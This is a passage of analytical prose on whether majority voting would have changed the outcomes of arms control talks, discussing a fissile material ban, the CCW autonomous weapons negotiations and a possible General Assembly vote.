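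Some of the talks would probably have failed under any voting rule. A majority could have adopted a ban on new weapons material over Pakistan's objection, but Pakistan would not have signed it, and India might then have refused as well. Russia could have walked out of the autonomous weapons talks in November 2026 if it had lost a vote. The 98 states might have obtained a treaty sooner, or some of them might have refused to join without the major powers.

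Well-known cases also give a distorted picture of how often consensus fails, because deadlocks draw complaints for years while agreements such as the CCW's 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded weapons get little attention. Nobody has a complete list of the treaties that governments never proposed because they expected a veto, or of those that passed because governments feared being left out of separate talks.

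The autonomous weapons talks may provide a better comparison. If Russia or the United States blocks a finished text in 2028 and supporters take the same text to the General Assembly, governments will have judged it both by consensus and by vote. The vote count will be much less informative than which states with advanced drone industries then ratify the treaty.
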